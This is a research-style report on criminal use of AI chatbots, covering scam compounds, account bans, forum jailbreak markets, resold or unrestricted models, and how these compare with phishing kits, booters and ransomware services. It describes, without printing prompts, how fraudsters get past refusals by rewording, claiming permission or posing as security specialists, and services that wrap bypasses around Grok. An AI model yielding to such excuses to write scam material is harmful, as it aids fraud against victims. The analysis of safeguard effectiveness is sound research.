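In scam compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia, criminal groups force people to defraud strangers online. Three former forced laborers told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT in the compounds to translate, role-play and write credible answers to victims' questions, according to Carrier Management's version of the investigation. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand before he was free to leave in April 2025. He said ChatGPT was the AI tool scammers used most.

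Three people are too few to show how common this is across the industry, but OpenAI's reports describe much the same work. In one early case, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that were used to translate short messages between Urdu and English for a fake-job scam. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes similar job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT were for simple tasks such as translation. Some pasted in a victim's message and asked for a reply in the voice of a fake investment expert.

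Such requests may need no bypass, because they look like ordinary correspondence. Even when a message is plainly part of a scam, refusing to translate it could hurt the victim, because the person asking may be a worried recipient rather than the scammer.

Anthropic has seen the same kind of use. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam whose operators gave Claude clumsy English and asked it to make the text sound like a native speaker's. North Koreans who held remote jobs at technology companies under false identities asked Claude for help with interviews, code and colleagues' small talk. About 80% of their use was consistent with having a job, and an honest employee could have sent many of the same requests.

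Other requests should have been easier to recognize as fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that generated images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a group that posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to other scammers. The group mostly used OpenAI's models for translation, but it also used them to make fake membership cards for a bar association. A third network ran a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. Some of its workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The network also used ChatGPT to write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment.

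OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT refused any of this at first, so it's unclear whether the scammers bypassed its safeguards or never triggered them.

The losses are also uncertain. OpenAI estimates that the dating scam defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. One letter to a victim demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200. OpenAI also thinks that targeted advertising did much to attract victims, so it's unclear how much of the money the scammers made because of the chatbot.

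Some of the people typing these requests may be victims themselves. Users in the Cambodian network recorded workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. A group that relies on forced labor loses very little when a worker has to spend a few minutes getting around a refusal.

### Account bans in practice

Banning an account is most useful before it has done anything. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated systems banned two of four new accounts linked to a North Korean malware group before the group had sent any requests. The group then abandoned the other two. But its campaign continued without those accounts, and outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims.

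Many bans come too late to prevent the first harm. Malware that Claude had written for the Russian-speaking developer appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files. The extortionist may have reached 17 organizations before Anthropic closed the accounts.

Banned users also come back. OpenAI says that scammers, especially large scam centers, very often try to restart and change their behavior to avoid detection. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the operator of a platform that gave biologists in blocked countries access to Claude returned within days of a ban, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. That operator was determined, technically skilled, and had paying customers, so an ordinary fraudster might take longer.

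Criminals can also get around a ban by using stolen access, which they trade among themselves. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, and data thieves who used one company's key for about three weeks.

Bans probably hinder scammers more when several companies act together, because a scam also needs a way to reach its victims. In one of OpenAI's cases, WhatsApp closed the groups that scammers had used to promote fake investments. The scammers then generated messages blaming the closure on a competitor's false report, but they could send these only to victims they could still contact.

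### Figures that would give a rate

A company can report only the misuse it finds out about, and outsiders sometimes find it first. Meta tipped off OpenAI about the Urdu translations, and Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp provided the lead on the Cambodian network. An independent researcher led Anthropic to a Telegram bot that used Claude and other models to write romance-scam messages and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Fraudsters who only want translations are probably the hardest to notice, so they may be underrepresented in the published cases.

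The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they benefit from showing that their monitoring works. Publishing even an alarming case can help them advertise how capable a model is.

A count of bans means little without a total to compare it with. If a company banned 1,000 accounts for fraud, it might have caught 80% of 1,250 fraudulent accounts or 1% of 100,000. The table shows what the companies would have to publish for outsiders to calculate useful rates.

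| Rate | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| How often the chatbot complies with fraudsters | Prohibited requests from fraudulent accounts, and how many of them the chatbot granted |
| Share of fraudulent accounts the company catches | Accounts banned for fraud, and an estimate of all fraudulent accounts |
| Help received before a ban | Days and granted requests between the first misuse and the ban |
| How often banned users return | Users banned for fraud, and how many of them open or steal another account |
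| How often bans hit honest users | Accounts banned for fraud, and how many of the bans were mistakes |

Translations and other ordinary-looking requests would need a separate count, because granting them doesn't show that a refusal failed.

OpenAI has indirectly published something close to a total for scammers' use of ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams, and said that people identified scams this way millions of times a month. This implies a lot of criminal use, although OpenAI presents the comparison as good news. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers used ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the estimate or what counts as one use, so the figure can't be converted into a number of scammers or victims.

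A company could estimate the number of fraudulent accounts by having people review a random sample. If they found 5 in a sample of 10,000, the estimate for a service with 100 million accounts would be about 50,000. With only five cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from 16,000 to 117,000. Reviewers would also miss fraudsters whose conversations looked innocent.

AI companies could more easily check their monitoring against tips from other companies. Suppose WhatsApp gave OpenAI a list of 200 ChatGPT accounts that scammers were using, and OpenAI had already flagged 50 of them. If those 200 were typical, OpenAI's monitoring would be catching about a quarter of such accounts. OpenAI already receives leads from WhatsApp, so it may have the data to calculate this.

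## What criminals say and buy on underground forums

On underground forums, where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice, users also complain about chatbots' refusals, share ways to bypass them, and advertise chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing. Some of these users gave up on chatbots too early to appear in a recovered log or an AI company's report.

### Bypasses that last about a week

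For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two of the researchers read about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 others. All three work at British universities and declare no competing interests.

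The 97,895 threads are a poor measure of criminals' interest in AI, because words like "model" turn up in many unrelated discussions. The researchers had an AI model sort the threads, and it put only 2.7% in categories about using AI for coding or hacking. Most of the threads they read closely came from that 2.7%, so the sample leans toward programming and away from scam writing.

Forum users at first had some success in bypassing the safety features of mainstream chatbots. After late 2024 many became frustrated, as working bypasses got harder to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many users thought that DeepSeek refused requests less often than the American chatbots. Others turned to open-weight models, where an old bypass keeps working, but these models were slower, gave worse answers and needed powerful hardware.

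If a bypass stops working within a week and each replacement takes an expert seven hours to invent, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test of a well-defended model, keeping one available all year takes about 364 hours. Divided among 100 users, that is less than four hours each. If every user also spends ten minutes a week finding and applying the new bypass, the total comes to about 12 hours per user per year. That is little work for somebody who lives off fraud, though it may put off somebody who is merely curious. A fraudster who needs only one good email doesn't have to keep finding new bypasses, because the email can still go out months after the bypass has stopped working.

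Hughes and colleagues, whose paper is otherwise critical of the AI industry, conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hinder novices who want to use chatbots for large-scale crime. But they don't count the complaints or the bypasses, so "a few days or a week" is an impression from reading many posts, not a measured average.

Another of their findings makes it less certain that refusals are what holds novices back. Sellers on the same forums offered chatbots without restrictions, and the researchers saw no significant evidence that these helped novices learn or build working tools. If these chatbots are of little use to novices, ChatGPT without its refusals might not be much use either. The comparison is imperfect because some of the unrestricted chatbots were very weak. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that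 it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model older than ChatGPT.

The study also contains little about ordinary consumer fraud, which the researchers think happens mostly in more professional groups. It does cover romance scams, where users worried that victims would recognize automated replies and that too many scammers were competing for the same people. One forum user who advised against using AI for programming said it seemed good enough for phishing. This fits the tests in which chatbots wrote scam emails after a little persuasion.

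### Why the logs look so different

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes logs in which simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get the model's help. This seems at first to conflict with forum users' struggle to find any bypass that lasted more than a week.

The two sources partly cover different people. Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge archive, and many of their users are beginners, while some of the attackers in the logs were highly skilled. But the logs also include beginners, such as the amateur who broke into 14 companies. He usually got past a refusal by rewording his request, so a difference in skill can't fully explain why the sources differ.

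How researchers found these people probably matters more. The forums probably make safeguards look stronger than they are, because someone whose bypass works has no reason to complain about it and a good reason to keep it secret. The logs are biased toward people who succeeded, so they probably make safeguards look weaker than they are.

Forum users often want a single bypass that makes a chatbot answer anything, while the attackers in the logs asked for help with one task at a time. Many of these were tasks a security tester might legitimately do. A company can block a bypass text once it has found a copy on a forum, but it can't reject everyone who claims to own a server, because many of them do. This would explain how the forums' bypasses could expire within days while an ordinary excuse kept working.

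ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a forum user who complains about having to pose as a certified security specialist. Another user replies that the problem must be OpenAI's models, whose restrictions get stronger with every update and have long made them unusable. Posing as a specialist evidently fails with some models or for some requests.

The type of product may also matter. Talos's logs came from coding agents, while the forum users talked mostly about chatbots. Of the six product names Hughes and colleagues tracked, ChatGPT appeared in the most threads and Codex in the fewest. A coding agent spends much of its time running commands on servers for paying programmers, so a request to scan a server may look less suspicious there than in a chat window. Measuring this effect would require sending the same requests to a company's chatbot and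 its coding agent.

The difference in dates is the least convincing explanation. The forum data end in December 2025, and several of the recovered logs are from 2026. If the companies had relaxed their safeguards in between, forum complaints should have declined. But ReliaQuest still found many in its forum review, published in mid-2026.

### Which models criminals prefer

According to ReliaQuest, criminals still use the strongest commercial models for quality and detailed research, and still share bypasses for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. But they find these models increasingly unreliable for crime, and many seem to be moving to uncensored versions of open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These versions behave more predictably and run privately on the user's own computer, where no company can cut off a session. Some forums have threads that rank them.

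ReliaQuest concludes that even imperfect safeguards are worth having, because they push criminals toward weaker models. This agrees with the Cambridge-led study. ReliaQuest sells security services but has no obvious interest in praising AI companies' safeguards. However, it doesn't say how many posts it read, so the size of the shift is unknown.

But a fraudster who only wants a polite email loses little by using a weaker model. ReliaQuest observes that many forum users just want a model that is good enough for the task.

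Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a similar market from the buyers' side. At the cheap end, criminals often still default to free tools and stolen access to ordinary AI services, mainly for routine work such as drafting phishing emails, translating messages to victims and fixing code.

Rapid7, another security company, believes that AI has widened the range of people who can do such work. A Cambridge-led study by Hughes and colleagues found little sign of this among novices up to the end of 2025. They may disagree partly because they use different evidence. Rapid7 illustrates its account mostly with sellers' websites, price lists and advertisements, which show what the sellers promise, while Hughes and colleagues looked for users who said the tools had worked.

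Interest in AI has grown. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, a follow-up to a study from November 2023, counted fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on a prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. By spring 2026, Sophos' *AI in the underground* described AI as a prominent topic. Since January, the company had also seen more criminals advertise for AI specialists, including "prompt engineers", who write instructions for models. Some criminals would apparently rather pay for this skill than learn it, possibly because refusals are hard to overcome. But legitimate companies hire prompt engineers too, so criminals may have other reasons.

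Many forum users remained skeptical. Some told others to rely on their own abilities, and some worried that AI would take work away from people who write malware for a living. Sophos didn't verify most of the claims sellers made about their AI tools.

### Chatbots that promise to refuse nothing

Criminals were selling unrestricted access to chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. Check Point's *Cybercriminals Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions to Generate Malicious Content* (2023) describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that gave each user 20 free queries and then charged $5.50 for every 100. The bot passed the queries to OpenAI's models through developer access.

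WormGPT became much better known later that year. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, advertised it as a chatbot for writing malware without ChatGPT's prohibitions. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), he then began adding restrictions because customers were trying to use it for ransomware and phishing. He closed the service in August 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that Cato Networks, a security company, traced two later tools to Grok and to a model from the French company Mistral AI. Rapid7 says the recent versions share no code with the original.

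Most sellers seem to have used models built by others from the start. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and others, which found that 212 services selling bypassed models relied on just eight underlying models between them.

Kriminal, one of the newest services, added a bypass to each customer's request, sent it to xAI's Grok and sold the answer, according to *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* by the security company ThreatDown. The service denies that it simply bypasses another company's model, calling itself "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". But ThreatDown found that the code of Kriminal's website named xAI as the main supplier and linked to the page where the operators topped up their credit. Kriminal operated on the open web, where Google listed it, and took payment in cryptocurrency.

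ThreatDown presents Kriminal as frontier AI for $12.99 a month, which seems to overstate what it offers. The code listed versions of Grok 3, an older model than the one Heiding and Lermen tested in 2025, although the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4. ThreatDown doesn't report how often Kriminal answered criminal requests. xAI's terms forbid both bypassing safety features and reselling answers, but according to SiliconANGLE, neither company has said publicly whether it took any action.

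Few people seem to have used Kriminal much. The seller claimed on its homepage that it had more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At the advertised price of ten cents a message, those messages would bring in $1,840. Revenue would be higher if some subscribers paid but hardly used the service, but the seller also has an incentive to exaggerate its numbers.

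Sophos found Luciferus on a hacking forum in August 2026. Its seller presents it as an alternative to bypassing ChatGPT or Claude, and claims to have built the model behind it. Sophos couldn't confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, no AI company can repair the weakness it depends on, which is an advantage over Kriminal. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for simple malware, it supplied code, though Markovic (2026) notes in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the researchers didn't run it.

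The table also includes MessiahGPT, which Ticong (2026) covers in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*. Its price comes from Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8*.

| Service | Year of the price | Advertised price | Model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot | 2023 | 20 free queries, then $5.50 per 100 | OpenAI's models |
| FraudGPT | 2023 | A few hundred dollars a month | Unclear at first; later a bypassed commercial model |
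| WormGPT copycat | 2026 | $15 or $50 a month | Unknown; other copycats used Grok or a Mistral model |
| MessiahGPT | 2026 | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | Unknown |
| Kriminal | 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month, with a limited free version | Mainly Grok |
| Luciferus | 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | Possibly Qwen |

These are asking prices, and nobody has published sales figures. Several new names appeared in 2026, but this doesn't prove that the market is growing, since a new name costs the seller almost nothing. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of such services had declined since early 2024, as users turned to bypassing the safety features of mainstream chatbots instead.

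Customers often had a low opinion of the services. Many reviewers in the Cambridge archive found them not particularly useful, and many posts are requests for free access. In its follow-up study, Sophos found only three new criminal chatbots in a year. The download link for one didn't work, the status of another was unclear, and a forum user dismissed the third as "no different" from normal ChatGPT. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services that exist to profit from the hype.

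If the three Luciferus subscriptions on the forum correspond to the three on its website, forum customers pay almost 60% more than website customers. This should worry a buyer, and Sophos found no explanation for the difference.

### Stolen and verified accounts

Criminals also buy ordinary access to ChatGPT, Claude and other mainstream services. The forums in the Cambridge archive had an active trade in resold accounts, and users asked for help getting around bans. Many buyers had reached their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account. These purchases aren't evidence that safety features were bypassed, because a chatbot normally refuses the same requests on a resold account as on any other.

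Some of these accounts are stolen. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, a report by the login security company Okta, analyzes data taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data, released on Telegram in August 2026, contained thousands of working login sessions for large technology and AI companies. It also contained dozens of working API keys, codes that let a program use a company's models at the account holder's expense. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums now runs on stolen keys.

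Accounts with fewer restrictions cost more. Anthropic and OpenAI give verified security testers more freedom, and ReliaQuest found forum users asking how to get such an account. One user claimed to have paid $500. A seller first offered verified accounts for $140 and later for up to $600, citing high demand. The same seller offered ordinary API keys at 80% below the official price.

That difference in pricing is the best sign in the forum research that refusals cost some criminals money. If the offers are genuine, the seller had to discount ordinary access heavily but could raise the price of access with fewer refusals. But buyers may also have been paying for a lower risk of a ban, and ReliaQuest couldn't verify that the seller had any accounts to deliver. The price is also very weak evidence of how hard it is to get a chatbot to write a scam email, because the verification programs cover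 security work.

### What a price can prove

Hughes and colleagues suggest that prices over time could show how well some safeguards work. Their example is services that used AI to make fake nude pictures of real women. One seller offered such pictures in 2023 for $1 each. If untrained people could have made them with a mainstream tool, the seller would have had few customers.

The same reasoning is weaker for chatbots, because people who don't want to bypass ChatGPT can get an uncensored model for free. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 such models. ThreatDown later counted 6,644 on the model-sharing website Hugging Face whose labels described them as uncensored or similar, and SiliconANGLE reports that people downloaded these more than 22 million times in 30 days. One person can download a model many times, and most of the downloads may have nothing to do with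 crime, since erotic role-play is a common use. But the downloads show that a paying customer isn't paying just to avoid refusals.

Customers may be paying mostly for convenience. They don't need a powerful computer and don't have to install anything. With a service like Kriminal, the seller also finds a new bypass when the old one stops working. A fraudster could reasonably pay $12.99 a month for that even if bypassing Grok took only a few minutes.

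Some buyers want access they can't easily get in their own country. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Check Point's *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI’s Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT* found Russian forum users discussing ways around OpenAI's checks on location, payment cards and phone numbers. For them, a Telegram bot at $5.50 per 100 queries could have been worth the money even if it had refused as often as ChatGPT did.

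Others pay for anonymity. Rapid7 thinks perceived safety is among the things buyers value most, and several services take cryptocurrency without asking for a name. But the protection is only partial. Kriminal sent its customers' requests to xAI, which could read them even if it didn't know who wrote them. Kriminal's operators could presumably read them too.

Some buyers are also cheated, paying for a "proprietary" criminal model and receiving a free one or nothing. Their purchases are evidence only that the advertisement persuaded them. A high price in this market can reflect customers' ignorance as easily as the strength of ChatGPT's safeguards.

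A low price is more informative, if the service works. If a fraudster can buy usable answers for $12.99 a month, then safeguards can't cost that fraudster much more than $12.99 a month, however hard they are to bypass without help. The risk of being cheated raises this limit. If only one service in five delivered what it promised, a buyer trying them one at a time for $12.99 each would spend about $65 on average to find a good one. Free trials lower the limit again, and MessiahGPT's 50 free queries might be all a small-time fraudster needs.

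Prices can't yet be used to track the strength of safeguards over time, because sellers keep changing the product, the model and the name. The closest comparison is between the Telegram bot of 2023 and Kriminal in 2026, which both resold an American company's model. The bot charged 5.5 cents per query, and Kriminal's subscriptions work out at between 5 and 6.5 cents per message if the customer uses the whole monthly allowance. These similar prices don't suggest that bypasses have become much more expensive to supply, but the models may have become cheaper to run, which would hide an increase.

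## What earlier criminal tools cost and demanded

People with little technical knowledge could commit cybercrime long before chatbots existed. In January 1995 Rekouche, then a teenage hacker, released an automated phishing feature in AOHell, his program for subscribers to the internet service America Online (AOL). His paper *Early Phishing* (2011) describes it as the first automated phishing tool available to the public. He isn't a neutral judge of its importance, but he knows how it worked and whom he designed it for.

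Rekouche and a few others had already been tricking new subscribers out of their passwords by hand. AOL usually took less than five minutes to close the account they were using, which left little time to send messages. AOHell sent the messages automatically and could reach 200 to 300 people before AOL reacted. It came with six ready-written messages and a help file that explained phishing. Users only had to be "willing to follow some instructions and press a few buttons", Rekouche writes. AOHell supplied beginners with scam text almost 28 years before ChatGPT appeared. By September 1995, it had dozens of imitators.

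Hughes and colleagues trace how such tools became an industry. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own. As hacker communities grew, beginners started with tools others had made, often without understanding them. Developers then began selling tools, and because many were hard to use, others made money helping customers run them. Renting out tools with this help included proved more profitable, and became known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Most cybercrime now relies on ready-made material, and beginners on the forums still find ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools.

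### Phishing kits and rented phishing services

By 2008 criminals could download phishing kits for free. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna collected several hundred that year for *There is No Free Phish*. Each contained a complete imitation of a website, usually a bank's or an auction site's. To set one up, the user changed a single line of code, and some kits included detailed instructions.

Many of these kits secretly sent the stolen data to someone besides the user, probably the kit's author. Of 379 different kits from download sites, 26 didn't work and 129 of the rest did this, so a beginner who picked one at random had about a 59% chance of getting a working kit that sent the data only to them. The hidden code often went unnoticed, since 61 of 150 working kits found on live phishing sites also contained it. But it didn't make a kit useless, because the user normally received the data too.

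Paid kits could be almost as cheap. A researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Researchers analyze 3,200 unique phishing kits* mentions smaller studies that found prices of $2 to $10. Prices can be this low because a few skilled authors can supply many customers, a division of labor that *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022) describes. Kit authors also copy from one another. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that their main components were very similar or identical.

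Rented services cost more and do more. Tycoon 2FA, which could get past the extra login code that many companies require, started at about $120, according to Cloudflare's *Threat brief* (2026). Cloudflare also found that RaccoonO365, which imitated Microsoft's login pages, cost $355 for 30 days or $999 for 90. W3LL cost about $500, according to the FBI, cited in Help Net Security's *W3LL phishing service sold for $500 dismantled by the FBI*.

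The best-documented service is LabHost, which operated from 2021 until police shut it down in April 2024. International membership cost £200 to £300 a month, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide*. Customers chose from existing fake sites or ordered new ones, and The Record reports that LabHost also hosted the pages. It offered delivery by text message or email and technical support on Telegram, according to *Phishers caught on the hook* by RIA, Estonia's state cybersecurity agency.

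LabHost took in just under £1 million in total. That is less than £500, or about two months of international membership, for each of the roughly 2,000 people who were paying for it in early 2024. The true average was probably lower, because this count leaves out people who had already canceled. RIA counts nearly 10,000 criminal users, which would bring the average down to about £100. Prosecutors put the losses from customers' crimes at more than £100 million, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met brings leader of fraud platform to justice*, so victims lost at least 100 times what LabHost charged. The subscription price can't have been much of an obstacle to a fraudster who knew how to use the service.

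Some services may have been a worse bargain. Microsoft, which obtained a court order against RaccoonO365 in 2025, found that the service had received at least $100,000 and had been used to steal at least 5,000 logins. If both figures were complete, customers paid about $20 per login. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) found in *Malware Finances and Operations* that the median price of access to a victim's accounts on Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace, was $5. Business email logins may sell for more, but a RaccoonO365 customer probably needed a plan for using the accounts, not just reselling them.

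Few LabHost customers went to prison quickly. Police arrested 37 suspects during the week of the takedown, equal to less than 2% of the number of paying users, and some of the 37 had helped run the site. But LabHost's records exposed many more users. British police messaged 800 of them, stating how much each had paid and how much data each had received. Estonian police prepared similar summaries for 700 of the most active users and advised them to confess, which many did. They also sent written warnings to another 1,500. LabHost's leader, Zak Coyne, was sentenced to eight and a half years.

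A single fake page seldom lasts long. RIA says Estonian authorities can now get one removed within minutes of detecting it. The service that makes these pages can last for years, because it keeps producing new ones. Tycoon 2FA had been running since August 2023 when Microsoft, Europol and others seized its websites in March 2026, and CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that it survived the seizure. Another service, Outsider, produced 700 new pages after Google led an operation against it (Mascellino, 2026, *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*). SniperDz was about ten years old when Interpol dismantled it (Poireault, 2026, *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform*). By comparison, a chatbot bypass that circulates on forums usually lasts a few days or a week.

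### Malware and exploit kits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an exploit kit packages one or more exploits for sale. In 2012 the Blackhole kit cost $1,500 a year or $200 a week, according to *Exploitation of Human Trust, Curiosity and Ignorance by Malware* (2020). It came with a manual, so customers didn't need much technical skill.

Better criminal tools cost more and were harder to get access to. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found a median price of $100 for hacking tools mentioned on ordinary forums, compared with $2,000 for exploits in a Russian market. That market admitted only people who were already active in related communities, so a beginner with $2,000 still couldn't buy an exploit there. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), which seems to cover the same market, found that standalone exploit packages, most of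 which contained a single exploit, cost about $3,000 on average. Malware packages mostly sold for $1,000 to $2,000.

Exploits lose value as people update their software, and *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) gives this as one reason their prices start high and then fall. Chatbot bypasses also lose value, but faster, because an AI company that closes a bypass in its own service closes it for everyone at once, while an old exploit still works on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the update.

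Chatbots and coding agents compete more directly with these products than with phishing kits, because they can write new code on request. But in the recovered chat logs, novices struggled to maintain the software they got this way, whereas someone who rented Blackhole could leave maintenance to its creator.

### Rented denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called "booters" have rented out such attacks since at least 2005. In 2015 a subscription normally cost between $10 and $300 a month, depending on how long each attack could last and how many the customer could run at once, according to *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015).

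The highest prices later seem to have fallen. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, report booter subscriptions from a few dollars a month, and about $20 for unlimited use. Customers need very little skill, and some booters accept commands typed into a chat channel. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams at school, and gamers have used them to knock opponents offline. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and is often too weak to shut down a major site, though it can block a home connection.

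Booters are hard to shut down permanently. In December 2022 the FBI seized the websites of 48 of the largest, and over half came back, typically within a day. After another round of seizures in May 2023, all the sites seized in that round returned, within a median of two days. The new sites looked much like the old ones but attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors, so the seizures still inconvenienced customers, who had to find the sites again.

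Using a booter is illegal, though many customers don't realize this. Police have mostly gone after the operators, because they believe the customers are largely minors. But customers also risk signing up for a booter run by the police. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters, let people register, and then showed them a warning. In a few cases, officers visited them in person.

A chatbot offers little to someone who wants this kind of attack. The attack needs no text, and a $20 subscription that requires no coding would be a better option than spending an evening trying to bypass a chatbot's safeguards to build a tool.

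### Ransomware-as-a-service

With ransomware-as-a-service, developers let other criminals, called affiliates, use their ransomware in return for part of the ransom. It first appeared in reports in 2016 and became widespread in 2019, according to *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022). The developers often provide a website where the victim can negotiate and pay. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) explains that affiliates avoid the initial cost of developing ransomware but still have to break into the victim's network, install the program and negotiate.

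Ransomware developers typically take a smaller share of the ransom than their affiliates. *Money Over Morals* (2023) cites a 22.5% split for several payments to the Conti group, which is presumably the developers' share. At that rate, on a ransom of $312,493, the average paid by organizations as of March 2021, the developers would get about $70,000 and the affiliate about $242,000.

Ransomware itself can be cheap to buy. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) cites a 2017 study that found prices from $0.50 to $3,000, with a median of $10.50. The paper estimates that a whole attack costs $4,200, about 400 times the median price of the program. Many of the cheapest products may have been worthless, but even a $3,000 program does nothing until somebody gets it onto the victim's computers. Of the four kinds of tool, ransomware required the most from its buyers, and a chatbot that only wrote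 the program would leave most of the work undone.

Affiliates can move to another group if theirs fails, but they may lose what they have already put into an attack. When the National Crime Agency took control of the LockBit group's systems in February 2024, it obtained thousands of keys that let victims recover their files and so gave them much less reason to pay.

### How a chatbot compares

The table compares these tools with a consumer chatbot on the six measures of ease, as well as on support and the risk to the customer. The prices come from different years and aren't adjusted for inflation.

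| Measure | Phishing kit or service | Malware or exploit kit | Booter | Ransomware-as-a-service | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | No refusals, but some free kits were broken | No refusals, but updated computers resist it | No refusals, but large sites often withstand it | No refusals, but the affiliate must break in first | Often one to three messages for a scam email; some requests always fail |
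| Time | Little setup | Little setup for a rented kit with a manual | Attacks last 5 to 10 minutes | No typical figure; the break-in is extra work | Minutes for an email, hours for well-defended subjects |
| Skill | Very little with a full service | Little to moderate | Very little | Considerable | Ordinary writing for an email, more for malware |
| Money | Nothing to about $500 for most | $1 to $8,000 | A few dollars to $20 a month | Often a share of the ransom | Nothing, or a subscription |
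| Duration | Pages are short-lived; services can last years | Until the victims update | Seized sites often return within days | As long as the group survives | Shared bypasses last about a week; a finished email keeps |
| Usable output | A working fake page, sometimes much more | Access to vulnerable computers | A brief outage | Locked files and a way to pay | Convincing text |
| Support | Instructions or live staff | Sometimes a manual | A simple control panel or chat commands | Payment and negotiation site | The chatbot explains its own answers |
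| Risk to the customer | Hidden copying of data; seized records | Paying for an exploit that soon stops working | Fake sites run by police | Police control of the group's systems | Account ban; stored conversations |

The time comparison is the weakest, because these market studies didn't measure how long beginners took to find a kit and get it running. Finding a trustworthy seller could easily take longer than persuading a chatbot to write an email. The money comparison is more reliable, and it shows that a chatbot saves a phisher at most a few hundred dollars a month, and nothing compared with a free kit.

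### The jobs in a phishing campaign

A chatbot's low price matters less if the fraudster still has to pay for the rest of the campaign. Phishing requires a message, a fake page, hosting, a list of addresses, a way to deliver the messages, and a way to turn the stolen details into money.

The clearest account of who does these jobs comes from a lawsuit that Google filed in November 2025 against the alleged sellers of Lighthouse, a phishing service based in China. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Google describes five cooperating groups. One supplies the software and page templates, another the lists of targets, and another the equipment for sending bulk text messages. A "theft group" turns the stolen details into money, and administrators run the support channels. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but RIA describes a similar division of labor in online fraud generally.

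| Job | Basic phishing kit | Full rented service | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Usually not included | Sometimes included | Yes, unless it refuses |
| Fake page | Yes | Yes, with hundreds of templates in Lighthouse | Can write code for one, unless it refuses |
| Hosting | No | Yes, in LabHost | Mostly advice |
| Addresses | No | Available from Lighthouse's partners | Can help find a few public ones |
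| Delivery | No | Yes, in LabHost | No |
| Collecting money | No | Available from Lighthouse's partners | Advice, and replies to victims |

A basic phishing kit provides the page and a chatbot the message, but the fraudster still needs a mailing list, a means of delivery and a way to cash out. A full service can provide nearly everything, and its templates may make the chatbot unnecessary. Google calls Lighthouse "phishing for dummies" in its complaint, according to Schneier on Security's *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites*, and the sellers offered licenses ranging from one week to permanent.

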